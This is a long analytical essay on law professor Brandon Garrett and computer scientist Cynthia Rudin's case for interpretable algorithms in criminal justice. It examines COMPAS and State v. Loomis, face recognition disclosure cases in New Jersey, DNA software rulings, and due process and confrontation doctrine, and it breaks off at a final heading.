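# Brandon Garrett on due process and algorithmic evidence in criminal courts

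## What Garrett means by black box and glass box AI, and his claim about accuracy

Brandon L. Garrett is a law professor at Duke University who studies wrongful convictions and the evidence behind them. He argues that American defendants' existing constitutional rights limit how police, prosecutors and judges may use artificial intelligence (AI), and that courts should presume against any system whose workings people cannot follow. Much of his argument depends on the technical claim that a model simple enough for a lawyer to read can predict as well as one that nobody can read.

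Brandon Garrett's Duke University faculty page, *Brandon L Garrett*, lists articles on false confessions, fingerprints, firearms evidence, eyewitnesses and bail. His interest in data goes back at least to *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), where he warned that errors in large databases could implicate innocent people while evidence that would clear them went unseen in the same archives. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke computer scientist who builds models that people can read, provides the technical side of his later work. *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (Garrett and Rudin, 2023) presents their joint case to scientists in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) makes it at length for lawyers in the Cornell Law Review. Writing alone, Garrett extended the argument to all kinds of government decisions in *Artificial Intelligence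 and Procedural Due Process* (2025), which Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes.

The software at issue does different jobs. A risk assessment scores how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court, and judges and parole boards consult it when deciding on bail, sentencing and release. Public agencies build most of these scores and show how each factor counts, so Garrett and Rudin do not consider most of them black boxes. The best-known exception is COMPAS, the privately owned score that a defendant challenged in State v. Loomis. Facial recognition software finds the face in a picture, converts its features into a numerical "faceprint" and searches a database for similar ones. Police usually use a hit as a lead, not as trial evidence. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a DNA sample containing several people's DNA points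 to a particular person, and prosecutors do use those results in court.

### Interpretable, explainable and transparent models

Garrett and Rudin use "predictive model" to mean a formula that takes facts about a person, such as age and criminal history, and returns a prediction, for instance a 14 percent chance of rearrest within two years. The machine learning algorithm is the separate procedure that builds this formula from past cases. A very complicated algorithm can still produce a formula that fits on an index card. The important question for a defendant is whether people can read the formula.

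They call a model interpretable, or a glass box, when a person can see which factors it used in a given case and how it combined them into the result. Transparency is a separate property, which a model has when its owner shares the formula so that outsiders can test it. A company might show each defendant the full reasoning behind his score but withhold the model as a whole. The model would then be interpretable but not transparent, and no researcher could check its accuracy on new cases. If a government published a formula with thousands of terms, anyone could test the model, but nobody could follow its reasoning.

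Garrett and Rudin distinguish explainable AI from interpretable AI, though the terms sound interchangeable. An explainable system comes with an after-the-fact account of its output, usually produced by a second program that probes the model from outside, and this account may not match what the model computed. Garrett's lecture slides, *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025), illustrate the problem with a photograph of a husky and two heat maps, one for the label "husky" and one for the label "flute". Garrett and Rudin point out that such maps often just highlight the edges in a picture, whether the answer is right or wrong. Different explanation methods also regularly disagree, and they tend to fail on close cases, where a defendant most needs a correct explanation.

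Garrett and Rudin apply "black box" both to models too complex for people to understand and to models whose owners conceal how they work. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article on forensic practice, also distinguishes trade secrets from computational complexity. The two problems need different remedies. A judge can cure secrecy by ordering the company to hand over its source code, under a protective order if need be. Complexity calls for a different model, because the same order does little for a defendant facing a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of calculations. The defense would receive a very large quantity of numbers and no reason for the result.

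Probabilistic genotyping seems to be opaque mostly because of secrecy. Its developers have claimed trade secret protection, but *From understanding to justifying*, an article on AI in forensic evidence, reports that statisticians understand precisely what every parameter in the equation represents. Facial recognition is often opaque both because it is secret and because its workings are hard to understand.

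### A score the defense can check

Garrett and Rudin's main example of a glass box is a pretrial formula from New Mexico, which scores the risk of new criminal activity from 0 to 13. Suppose a court scores a 21-year-old whose file shows one earlier misdemeanor conviction, one missed court date in the past two years, and a pending charge that is a clerical mistake.

| Factor | Points available | File as recorded | File corrected |
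|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or under at arrest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge at the time of the offense | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1, or 2 for three or more | 0 | 0 |
| Missed pretrial court dates, past two years | 1, or 2 for two or more | 1 | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | **4** |

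The mistake accounts for three of the seven points. Defendants generally know whether they have another charge pending, so a lawyer who goes through the sheet with the client can find the error and tell the judge how it changed the score. If they saw only the score of 7, neither of them would know that the charge had counted. The sheet also shows that the formula gives no points for the offense that led to the current arrest, which may surprise a judge who would have given it the most weight. The sheet does not show how accurate the score is, so someone has to validate the formula by testing it on data that its builders did not use.

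Garrett and Rudin argue that criminal records are bad enough for such a check to matter a good deal. They cite Virginia's sentencing commission, which noted in 2021 that 45 percent of the cases it examined lacked the defendant's gender and 35 percent lacked the defendant's race. The value of the stolen goods was missing in 68 percent of larceny cases, the name of the drug in 49 percent of drug cases, and a description of the victim's injury in 37 percent of assault cases. In Herring v. United States (2009), police had arrested a man on a warrant that had been withdrawn months earlier but still appeared in the sheriff's database.

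The Virginia figures count missing entries, which are easier to notice than false ones, and they don't measure how often the kind of mistake in the example occurs. A glass box model lets a defendant correct his own file, but it cannot correct the thousands of old files from which someone derived its weights. If those files reflect where police chose to make arrests, the model will too, though its weights will at least be open to challenge.

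### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Lawyers and computer scientists have commonly assumed that models people can read are less accurate, and judges have been reluctant to insist on such models if that means giving up correct predictions. Garrett and Rudin call this assumption a myth, but the strength of their own claim has varied. In 2023 they wrote that glass box AI can be more accurate than the alternatives and that black boxes do predictably worse in settings like the criminal system. By March 2026 Duke Law was describing research in which interpretable AI performs "just as well". Equal accuracy is easier to support, and it is enough to remove accuracy as an excuse for using a black box.

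The claim applies mainly to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, such as ages, conviction counts and dates. Rudin had already argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when the columns hold meaningful information, complicated and simple methods often show no significant difference in performance. Garrett and Rudin report one theory of why. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends heavily on chance. When an outcome is that random, many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

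Their favorite piece of evidence is a one-sentence rule that predicts rearrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else. The rule comes from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin. They wrote a program that searches the possible short lists of if-then rules and proves that it has found the best one for the given data. They ran it on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. They split the records into ten parts, built the rules on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

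Rule lists of this kind were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 percent, if a medium or high COMPAS score counts as a prediction of rearrest. Neither figure is impressive, since about 46 percent of the group faced a new charge and guessing "no" every time would have been right around 54 percent of the time. Angelino and colleagues concluded that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions.

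Dressel and Farid, who were not part of Rudin's group, reached a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). Their formula used only age and prior convictions, and it was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which they described as having 137 inputs. They also found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise.

The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputed the comparison. It wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has six inputs, and that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the prediction. Garrett's 2025 slides still give the number as 137. If equivant is right, COMPAS is a small model, like the short rules it was compared with. The comparison would then show that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, which is damaging for a product sold as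 proprietary, but it would provide little evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy.

Another comparison in the rule-list study gives better evidence on whether complexity improves accuracy. Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other methods on the Broward records, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. But those methods all used the same few facts about each person, and complex methods might do better with more information. equivant's second complaint was that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their formula on the same sample. The ten-part test largely resolves that concern for the rule lists, though all its records came from one county.

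In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. They also tested fuller files, using two other sets of records and adding ten facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, to the original five. The extra facts improved how well a model ranked people from low risk to high, but barely changed the proportion of correct yes-or-no predictions. That proportion could hardly have changed, because few people in those records had an estimated risk above 50 percent, so the best answer was "no" for almost everybody.

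This counts against the idea that age and a record of priors are enough. It is much weaker evidence against Garrett and Rudin's position, because the model that improved was a logistic regression, which weights each factor and adds up the results. A lawyer would want a calculator to work through fifteen factors, but could still see what each one contributed.

All of these experiments are several years old, and they compared simple rules with the complex methods available at the time. A newer method might do better on the same data. There is some reason to doubt that it would do much better, because rearrest depends partly on chance and no model can recover information that the records do not contain.

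None of the experiments tests the bolder claim that black boxes do worse in practice. Each scored models on the records as they stood, and none had lawyers check the score sheet for mistakes. The New Mexico example makes it plausible that lawyers would find some, but we don't know how many.

### Faces and other images

Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for raw data such as images, sound and large bodies of text. Facial recognition uses such data, so the results on rearrest are not evidence about it. But they argue that a neural network can be interpretable if its designers build it that way. They cite a 2019 experiment with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. The network displays the matching parts, so a user can see that it labeled a bird a red-bellied woodpecker because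 of the bright red cap. They say it was as accurate as comparable black boxes.

Sorting birds into known species is a different task from a police search, which tries to pick one stranger out of a database of millions. A court would need error rates to know how often two different people's eyes look alike, and a display showing that two pairs of eyes are similar would not provide them. *From understanding to justifying* bases an objection on this point. It argues that deep learning models, the large neural networks now common in biometrics, weigh evidence very well, that experts can validate them, and that they are less prone to bias than human examiners. On this view, a court may trust a method because of its tested record, even if nobody can follow its steps.

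Garrett and Rudin's best answer is that the testing has often not happened. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that the FBI had made only limited checks of its face searches before adopting them and had not assessed the accuracy of the outside systems it used. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms that year, it found that some misidentified Black faces up to a hundred times more often than white ones. According to Duke Law, Garrett and Rudin are now writing an article on reliability testing. Garrett described the government's choice there as between interpretable, well-tested AI and black box AI "of uncertain reliability". That omits a thoroughly tested black box, the alternative he most needs to address for face recognition.

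## What due process and confrontation require when an algorithm produces the evidence

Garrett's constitutional argument starts from the old rule that before the government takes away a person's life, liberty or property, it must tell him why and give him a chance to answer. In his 2025 article on procedural due process, Garrett argues that this duty stays the same when an agency hands a decision to an AI system. A judge would raise serious due process concerns by denying bail without saying why, or by relying on a score that nobody could explain. People cannot contest factors that nobody can identify, and Garrett told Duke Law that "a black box system offers no notice." He therefore concludes that the government must use interpretable, properly tested systems or justify not doing so.

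A civil case from Texas comes close to accepting this reasoning. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a school district scored its teachers with a private company's secret formula and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers could not check whether their scores were right, and a federal court let their due process claim go forward. It added that the company could keep its trade secrets, because the district could stop using the scores to dismiss people. The two sides then settled.

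The most disputable claim is that people cannot contest what they cannot read. In Florida v. Harris (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-detection dog's record in training could be enough to justify a search, though no handler can explain how the dog reaches its answer. A defendant could still challenge the dog's training and mistakes, and could challenge a well-tested face recognition system in much the same way. Garrett and Rudin reply that a system that works on average may still have failed in the case at hand. Harris also concerned a search, which requires much less proof than a conviction.

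Garrett and Rudin make their strongest claims about trials. They concede that due process requires less during investigations, bail hearings and sentencing, but they would still require a glass box there because they see so little justification for anything else. That seems more a policy argument than a reading of current law. If the Constitution requires less at those stages, a fairly weak justification may be enough.

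### The Mathews test

Courts often decide how much process a person is due by applying Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits. A judge weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error under existing procedures, and the likely benefit of an extra safeguard against the government's interest, including the cost of doing more. In a 2025 article, Garrett asks in similar terms whether the risk of error and the harm to rights justify doing without interpretable and adequately tested AI.

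For a bail score, the test favors the defendant. He may lose his freedom, and a readable score sheet lets a lawyer catch mistakes in his record. If a simple formula also predicts as well as a secret one, the government gives up very little by switching. The government has a stronger argument in face recognition cases, because nobody has shown that a readable system can search a police database equally well. But a judge cannot estimate the risk of error if nobody has tested the face recognition system under realistic conditions.

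Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected in 2008 that the Mathews test is poorly suited to weighing the cost of deciphering software. Working out how a program reaches its results is expensive, but the agency pays for it once and benefits from every later decision that comes out right. If a review costs $100,000 and the program is used on 10,000 people, the review costs $10 a person, but a judge hearing one person's claim may see only the $100,000. A glass box avoids much of this problem because nobody has to decipher it, although someone must still pay to build it and replace the old system.

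Medina v. California (1992) is a more serious obstacle. The case was about who must prove that a defendant is unfit to stand trial, and the Supreme Court declined to use the Mathews test for state rules of criminal procedure. It asked instead whether the rule violated a principle so deeply rooted in tradition that it counts as fundamental. That is much harder for a defendant to show, and evidence that a glass box would be cheap and accurate does not prove it. Garrett can argue that the right to answer the state's evidence is such a principle, but a court could agree and still think that cross-examination and error rates protect that right well enough.

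Some federal courts have applied the Mathews balancing test to bail procedures, so the balancing argument is easier to make about bail than about trial. Garrett and Rudin claim the most about trial, but there they need to rely on more specific rights.

### Disclosure and the right to counsel

Brady requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the defense, even if the defense has not asked for it. The duty covers evidence that would discredit a prosecution witness as well as evidence of innocence, and it includes evidence the police hold. Garrett and Rudin argue that when an expert presents an AI result, the defense should receive whatever would help it challenge the expert or the calculation. They add that no such evidence will exist unless the system is a glass box.

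That addition weakens their argument. Brady requires prosecutors to hand over favorable evidence the state has, but it does not require the state to choose methods that generate more. In Arizona v. Youngblood (1988), the Supreme Court said that police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular tests. If nobody knows why a neural network preferred one face to another, the prosecutor has no explanation to withhold. Brady is more useful for information that already exists, such as known error rates, a detective's edits to a photograph, and the other faces the search returned.

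Even then, the evidence must be material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the outcome. Florida's Lynch v. State, which Garrett contrasts with Arteaga in his slides, shows how hard this can be to prove. Police had used face recognition to identify a man who sold drugs to undercover officers, and Willie Lynch asked for the other photographs the search had returned. The appeals court ruled against him, partly because he could not show that the people in those photographs, which he had never seen, looked like him.

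Garrett and Gershowitz (2026) later studied this limit in *The Brady Materiality Standard*. They examined more than 100 rulings from 2015 to 2019 in which courts found that prosecutors had withheld evidence that was favorable but not material. In 77 percent of these rulings, the evidence served only to discredit a witness. More than half of the 81 rulings that did find a Brady violation involved evidence of innocence.

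Information about software will often be the kind that discredits a witness, so these numbers are discouraging for defendants. Some of that kind of evidence may have mattered less, however, so the numbers do not prove that judges undervalue it. The reasoning in some rulings is better evidence of a problem. In nearly 10 percent of the "favorable but not material" cases, the court considered only how guilty the defendant looked, not what his lawyer could have done with the missing evidence. Fewer than 10 percent of those cases involved forensic evidence of any kind, so the study provides little evidence about algorithms specifically.

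Rule 16 of the federal criminal rules is easier to satisfy, because a defendant is entitled to documents and objects that are material to preparing his defense and need not show that they would change the verdict. However, the rule covers only what the government possesses or controls, which may leave out a private company's source code. State rules on access to the records behind forensic work vary widely.

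Garrett and Rudin also invoke the right to effective counsel. In Hinton v. Alabama (2014), the Supreme Court repeated that in some cases the only reasonable defense requires an expert. Garrett and Rudin argue that no lawyer can meaningfully defend a client against an AI result unless the AI is a glass box. This describes the lawyer's difficulty well, but courts use the right to counsel mainly to judge what the lawyer did, and a lawyer has not performed badly if she asks for the code and the judge refuses.

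### Can a defendant confront a machine?

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine unless the analysts were available for questioning. In Bullcoming v. New Mexico (2011), it held that an analyst who had neither performed nor observed a blood-alcohol test could not testify in place of the analyst who performed it. Garrett and Rudin apply the same reasoning to AI. If an expert reports a black box's conclusion but cannot say which factors produced it, the defense lawyer cannot learn the reasons by questioning the expert.

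However, the right covers "testimonial" statements by witnesses, and both cases were about statements by people. Justice Sotomayor noted in Bullcoming that the state had not relied on machine-generated results alone, such as a printout from a laboratory instrument. A federal appeals court had already held in United States v. Washington (2007) that raw data from laboratory machines were not any person's statements.

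Garrett and Rudin address this in a footnote citing *Machine Testimony* (2017) by Andrea Roth, a law professor who argues that the legal system should test the credibility of machines' claims much as it tests the credibility of human witnesses. The footnote gives little support to such a large part of their case. Unless a court accepts something like Roth's view, the right to confront the expert does not extend to a right to a readable model.

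In Smith v. Arizona (2024), an expert based his opinion on the notes and report of an absent analyst. The Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats such statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if true, prosecutors are offering them for their truth. Prosecutors therefore cannot avoid the Confrontation Clause by calling the statements background. The Court left open whether those particular statements were testimonial. A defendant could use the ruling against an expert who merely passes on someone else's account of what a program found, but he would still have to show that a person's testimonial statement was involved.

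New York's highest court rejected a confrontation claim about software in People v. Wakefield (2022). Prosecutors had used TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program, and the defendant, John Wakefield, wanted its source code. The program's developer, Mark Perlin, had testified, so Wakefield's lawyer could question him. The lower appeals court had treated Perlin, not the code, as the source of the statement. That reasoning works less well for a machine learning model, because its developer may not know why it gave a particular result.

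### When courts open the software

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program New York City's medical examiner wrote to interpret complex DNA mixtures, shows what secrecy can hide. In People v. Collins (2015), prosecutors wanted an expert to tell jurors that one mixture was 972,000 times more probable if it came from Collins and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people.

This figure is easy to mistake for the odds that Collins was a contributor, which also depend on how likely he was to be one before the test. Suppose any three of four million people could have left the sample, and nothing else connected Collins to it. The odds that he was one of the three would be 3 to 4,000,000 before the test. Multiplying those odds by 972,000 gives about 0.73 to 1, or a 42 percent chance. If an error in the code had made the program overstate its figure tenfold, the chance would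 be only about 7 percent.

The judge called FST "truly a 'black box'" because defense experts could not run it with theories that differed from the prosecution's. They could not, for example, test how the figure would change if four people had contributed. He excluded the evidence as not reliable enough, though several other New York courts had admitted FST results.

In another case, in 2016, a federal judge ordered the medical examiner to disclose FST's code. Outside experts found serious flaws, including in how the program grouped people by race, and the office stopped using it. In 2019 a New York trial judge suggested a review of any convictions that had resulted from the program, citing estimates that its conclusions could be wrong more than half the time when there were four or more contributors.

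Courts have nevertheless disagreed about whether defendants may examine software, and three of them disagreed about the same program.

| Case | Software | Decision on access |
|---|---|---|
| State v. Chun (New Jersey, 2008) | Alcotest breath test | Maker must release source code for independent review |
| Commonwealth v. Foley (Pennsylvania, 2012) | TrueAllele | No independent review of the software |
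| State v. Pickett (New Jersey, 2021) | TrueAllele | Defense may see source code and development records under a protective order |
| People v. Wakefield (New York, 2022) | TrueAllele | No source code |
| State v. Arteaga (New Jersey, 2023) | Face recognition | State must supply everything requested, including source code |
| State v. Miles (New Jersey, 2026) | Face recognition | State must identify its tools and how it used them; source code only if the defendant shows a particular need |

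In Foley the court worried that nobody could sell TrueAllele if it were available for free. But a defense expert who inspects code under a protective order does not make it available to competitors. The Wakefield court gave a better reason, which was that studies had shown the program to be reliable and that scientists in the field accepted it, though the court admitted that the developer had taken part in many of the studies.

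The Pickett court thought published studies were not enough and wanted the code independently examined before a judge decided whether the program was reliable. Chun somewhat supports that caution, since the review there revealed significant errors, although the court later accepted the breath test as generally reliable after certain changes.

### Arteaga and Miles

Face recognition usually supplies only a lead, but courts in two New Jersey cases rejected the prosecution argument that this makes the software irrelevant to the trial.

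Francisco Arteaga became a suspect in a 2019 armed robbery after West New York police sent surveillance footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there ran still images through face recognition and found his old mugshot. Two store employees then picked him out of a photo array, though one of them had not been in the store during the robbery. Arteaga asked for thirteen items, including the program's error rates, the edited images, the other candidate matches and the source code.

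The trial judge refused to order disclosure, and the appeals court reversed him in an opinion by Mawla (2023). Garrett and Rudin's article and Duke Law's summary both incorrectly state that the trial judge ordered disclosure. According to a New Jersey Courts summary, the appeals court reversed because Arteaga needed the material to build a defense and challenge the identification, the technology was new and untested, and the state had raised no trade secret objection. The state had already obtained some information from the NYPD.

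Arteaga never received the rest. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state. After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, Arteaga pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. The Innocence Project (2025), which works to free wrongly convicted people, had argued in a brief that the NYPD was part of the "prosecution team" because it ran the search for the New Jersey authorities. On that view, prosecutors had a duty to find out what the NYPD knew and disclose anything that helped the defense.

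The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the Arteaga ruling in June 2026. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had shown an informant video from a nearby street. The informant knew one of the men in it as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. Police ran his profile picture through face recognition, which produced a mugshot of Tybear Miles. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, and another put his photographs in the first five places. No witness identified Miles as the shooter.

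The trial judge ordered the state to turn over the same thirteen items as in *Arteaga*. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) ruled for a unanimous court that defendants are not automatically entitled to that list. The state still had to identify the software, its version, its operator and its database, disclose key measures of its performance, and show which images the state had used and what the software returned. Miles could use this information to question the identifications and the investigation, or to suggest that one of the other candidates was guilty. Fasciale wrote that a fair trial would require at least this basic information in most cases.

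For trade secrets such as source code, the court adopted the two steps from Pickett. The state must first show good cause for secrecy, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need". Judges look at how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether a protective order would guard the company's property. Arteaga had submitted a detailed expert statement, but Miles had not, and Miles's lawyer told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

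This order makes sense if the state promptly produces the basic information, which an expert can use to explain what else the defense needs. It works badly if prosecutors reply that they have nothing to give. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office told New Jersey Monitor in 2024 that prosecutors were doing this despite the Arteaga ruling and were telling defense lawyers to issue their own subpoenas. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least eight wrongful arrests nationally from face recognition errors, so the basic information may matter more to most defendants than the code.

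These rulings also depend heavily on New Jersey law, which gives defendants broad access to the prosecution's file and generally requires them to show only that the material is relevant. Fasciale cited Brady as well, but a court in a state with narrower rules could agree with his reading of Brady and still order less disclosure.

### Would source code be enough?

Garrett and Rudin call orders like the one in Pickett important, but say they give the defense less than a glass box system would, which shows how it reached its conclusion in a particular case. With a neural network, an expert who had the code still could not say why the system selected a particular face.

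For DNA software the difference is smaller, because an expert who has the code, the development records and permission to run the program can change an assumption and see how that affects the result. As Garrett and Rudin acknowledge, the city refused to disclose FST. The software was not too complicated to understand, and experts found its flaws once they could read the code. FST and the Alcotest are therefore good evidence for giving outsiders access, but neither shows that access would have failed without an interpretable model.

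## State v. Loomis, COMPAS and the equal protection argument

The best-known American ruling on a secret algorithm concerns its use in sentencing rather than at trial. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offenses because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them.

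Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. It rated Loomis from one to ten on pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, and all three ratings were high. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to impose. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk tools and Loomis's history, including his history under supervision. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, with six in confinement and five under supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

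### Why Loomis lost

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and made three due process claims. He first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check his score because Northpointe (now equivant), which owned COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. He relied on Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defense never saw. Wisconsin courts had already extended Gardner to sentences other than death.

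In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley of the Wisconsin Supreme Court called the comparison with *Gardner* "imperfect". Loomis had the same document as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. He could check the entry listing twelve earlier arrests, for example, or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

The court was less sure that the scores were accurate. It cited a New York study that found the general scale satisfactory, and a 2007 review for California that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A later California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet finished its own validation, and the court said it was in no position to judge the science.

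Loomis's second claim was that COMPAS scored him as a member of a group, much as an insurer rates drivers. In its own guidance, the corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. The court agreed that letting such a score determine a sentence would raise due process problems, but found that Loomis's score had not determined his. It expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the defendant.

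Loomis's third claim was about COMPAS's use of gender. He believed that the formula counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court thought either use was acceptable because men reoffend more often than women, so a score that ignored gender would be inaccurate for both. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

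The court nevertheless limited the tool. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- The company has kept the weights secret.
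- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority defendants as high risk.
- Wisconsin has not validated the tool on its own population, and any such tool needs constant monitoring.
- The company designed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply together. When the alternative to probation is prison, as it was for Loomis, a judge who considers a score in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely also considers it in deciding whether to imprison them. The court avoided this difficulty by finding that the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight", relying on his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. That statement is weak evidence because he made it when Loomis was challenging the sentence, and he had originally listed the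 risk tools among his reasons. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

Two justices wrote concurrences. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. In its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company (now equivant) presented the ruling as approval of COMPAS in sentencing. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so Loomis binds only Wisconsin's courts.

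### Garrett and Rudin's reading of the case

Garrett and Rudin object that the warnings do not let anyone check an individual score. A judge who learns that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still cannot tell whether it did so for the defendant being sentenced. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes an earlier comment in which Garrett made a related point. The Wisconsin court stressed that judges could discount the score, but a judge who cannot see the formula understands it no better than the defense does.

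An argument by Rudin, Wang and Coker is a good answer to the court's reliance on judicial discretion. A defendant may have joined a drug treatment program that the database does not record. A judge who does not know how many points age and past arrests contributed to the score cannot tell how far to adjust it, and can only ignore the score or largely accept it.

Other parts of Garrett and Rudin's account are less fair to the opinion. They write that the court rejected Loomis's claims while emphasizing "the proprietary nature of COMPAS". The court used that phrase to describe his argument and to warn judges, and it never held that a trade secret outweighs a defendant's rights. They also say the court did not address typing errors in the data, but it partly did, by pointing to the 21 answers that Loomis could check.

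Garrett and Rudin also claim that the defense sought the source code "but not information regarding how COMPAS functioned". The opinion does not mention source code. It records Loomis's argument that he could not verify the score without seeing how the company weighed the factors and calculated the result. That is close to Garrett and Rudin's own definition of interpretability. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, complained that judges did not know whether COMPAS was comparing defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

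The defense may have asked for source code at some other stage, but the claim that failed was largely the one Garrett and Rudin would have wanted Loomis to bring. The ruling therefore weakens their argument more than they admit. They can fairly reply that Loomis wanted judges to stop using COMPAS at sentencing, not to replace it with a readable score. The majority never considered whether a readable score would predict as well, although Abrahamson cited a study suggesting that four simple facts predicted as well as COMPAS.

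### Miscalculated scores

Whether 21 visible answers are enough depends on how often scores are wrong and whether the person affected can prove the error. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) looked for errors in the Broward County data and found people with long criminal records and very low scores, including a man with a history of cocaine trafficking and felony battery who received the lowest possible score, 1.

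According to the company's guide, only a person's age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The researchers estimated that these effects change little among older people. They concluded that such low scores should be impossible unless someone had entered information wrongly or left it out. But they could not prove that any particular score was a mistake, because they had neither the formula nor all of its inputs.

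They also argued that a long form makes typing errors almost inevitable. At a hypothetical error rate of 1 percent per answer, a form with 137 questions would contain about 1.4 errors on average, and roughly three forms in four would contain at least one. But most of the questions do not affect the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues accepted in 2020 that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. At the same error rate, about 23 percent of violence scores would include a wrong answer, and many of those answers would change the score very little.

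Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for the company, wrote that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" in a practitioners' guide for a full technical account, and had counted charges where COMPAS counts arrests. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the score and criminal history, which weakens their earlier suggestion that past crimes had surprisingly little effect. The exchange also supports their complaint about secrecy, since they needed the company to tell them what to count.

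Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Defendants do not get that access, and in Loomis the state's lawyer does not seem to have benefited from it either.

Glenn Rodríguez's case is the best evidence against the Wisconsin court's reasoning. A parole board denied him parole after someone miscalculated his COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry on his form only afterwards, and he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected the score. Rodríguez had the questions and answers, which the court thought gave Loomis a fair chance to respond, but he also needed to know how COMPAS weighted the answers.

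We can't tell from one case how common such errors are, and readable scores can also be wrong. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander. Agencies can also choose the wrong tool. According to Garrett and Rudin, Broward County apparently spent years basing pretrial decisions on a COMPAS score designed for parole.

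Even correct scores can become less accurate as populations change. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, gives this as a reason for continual retesting.

### How Loomis would come out under their approach

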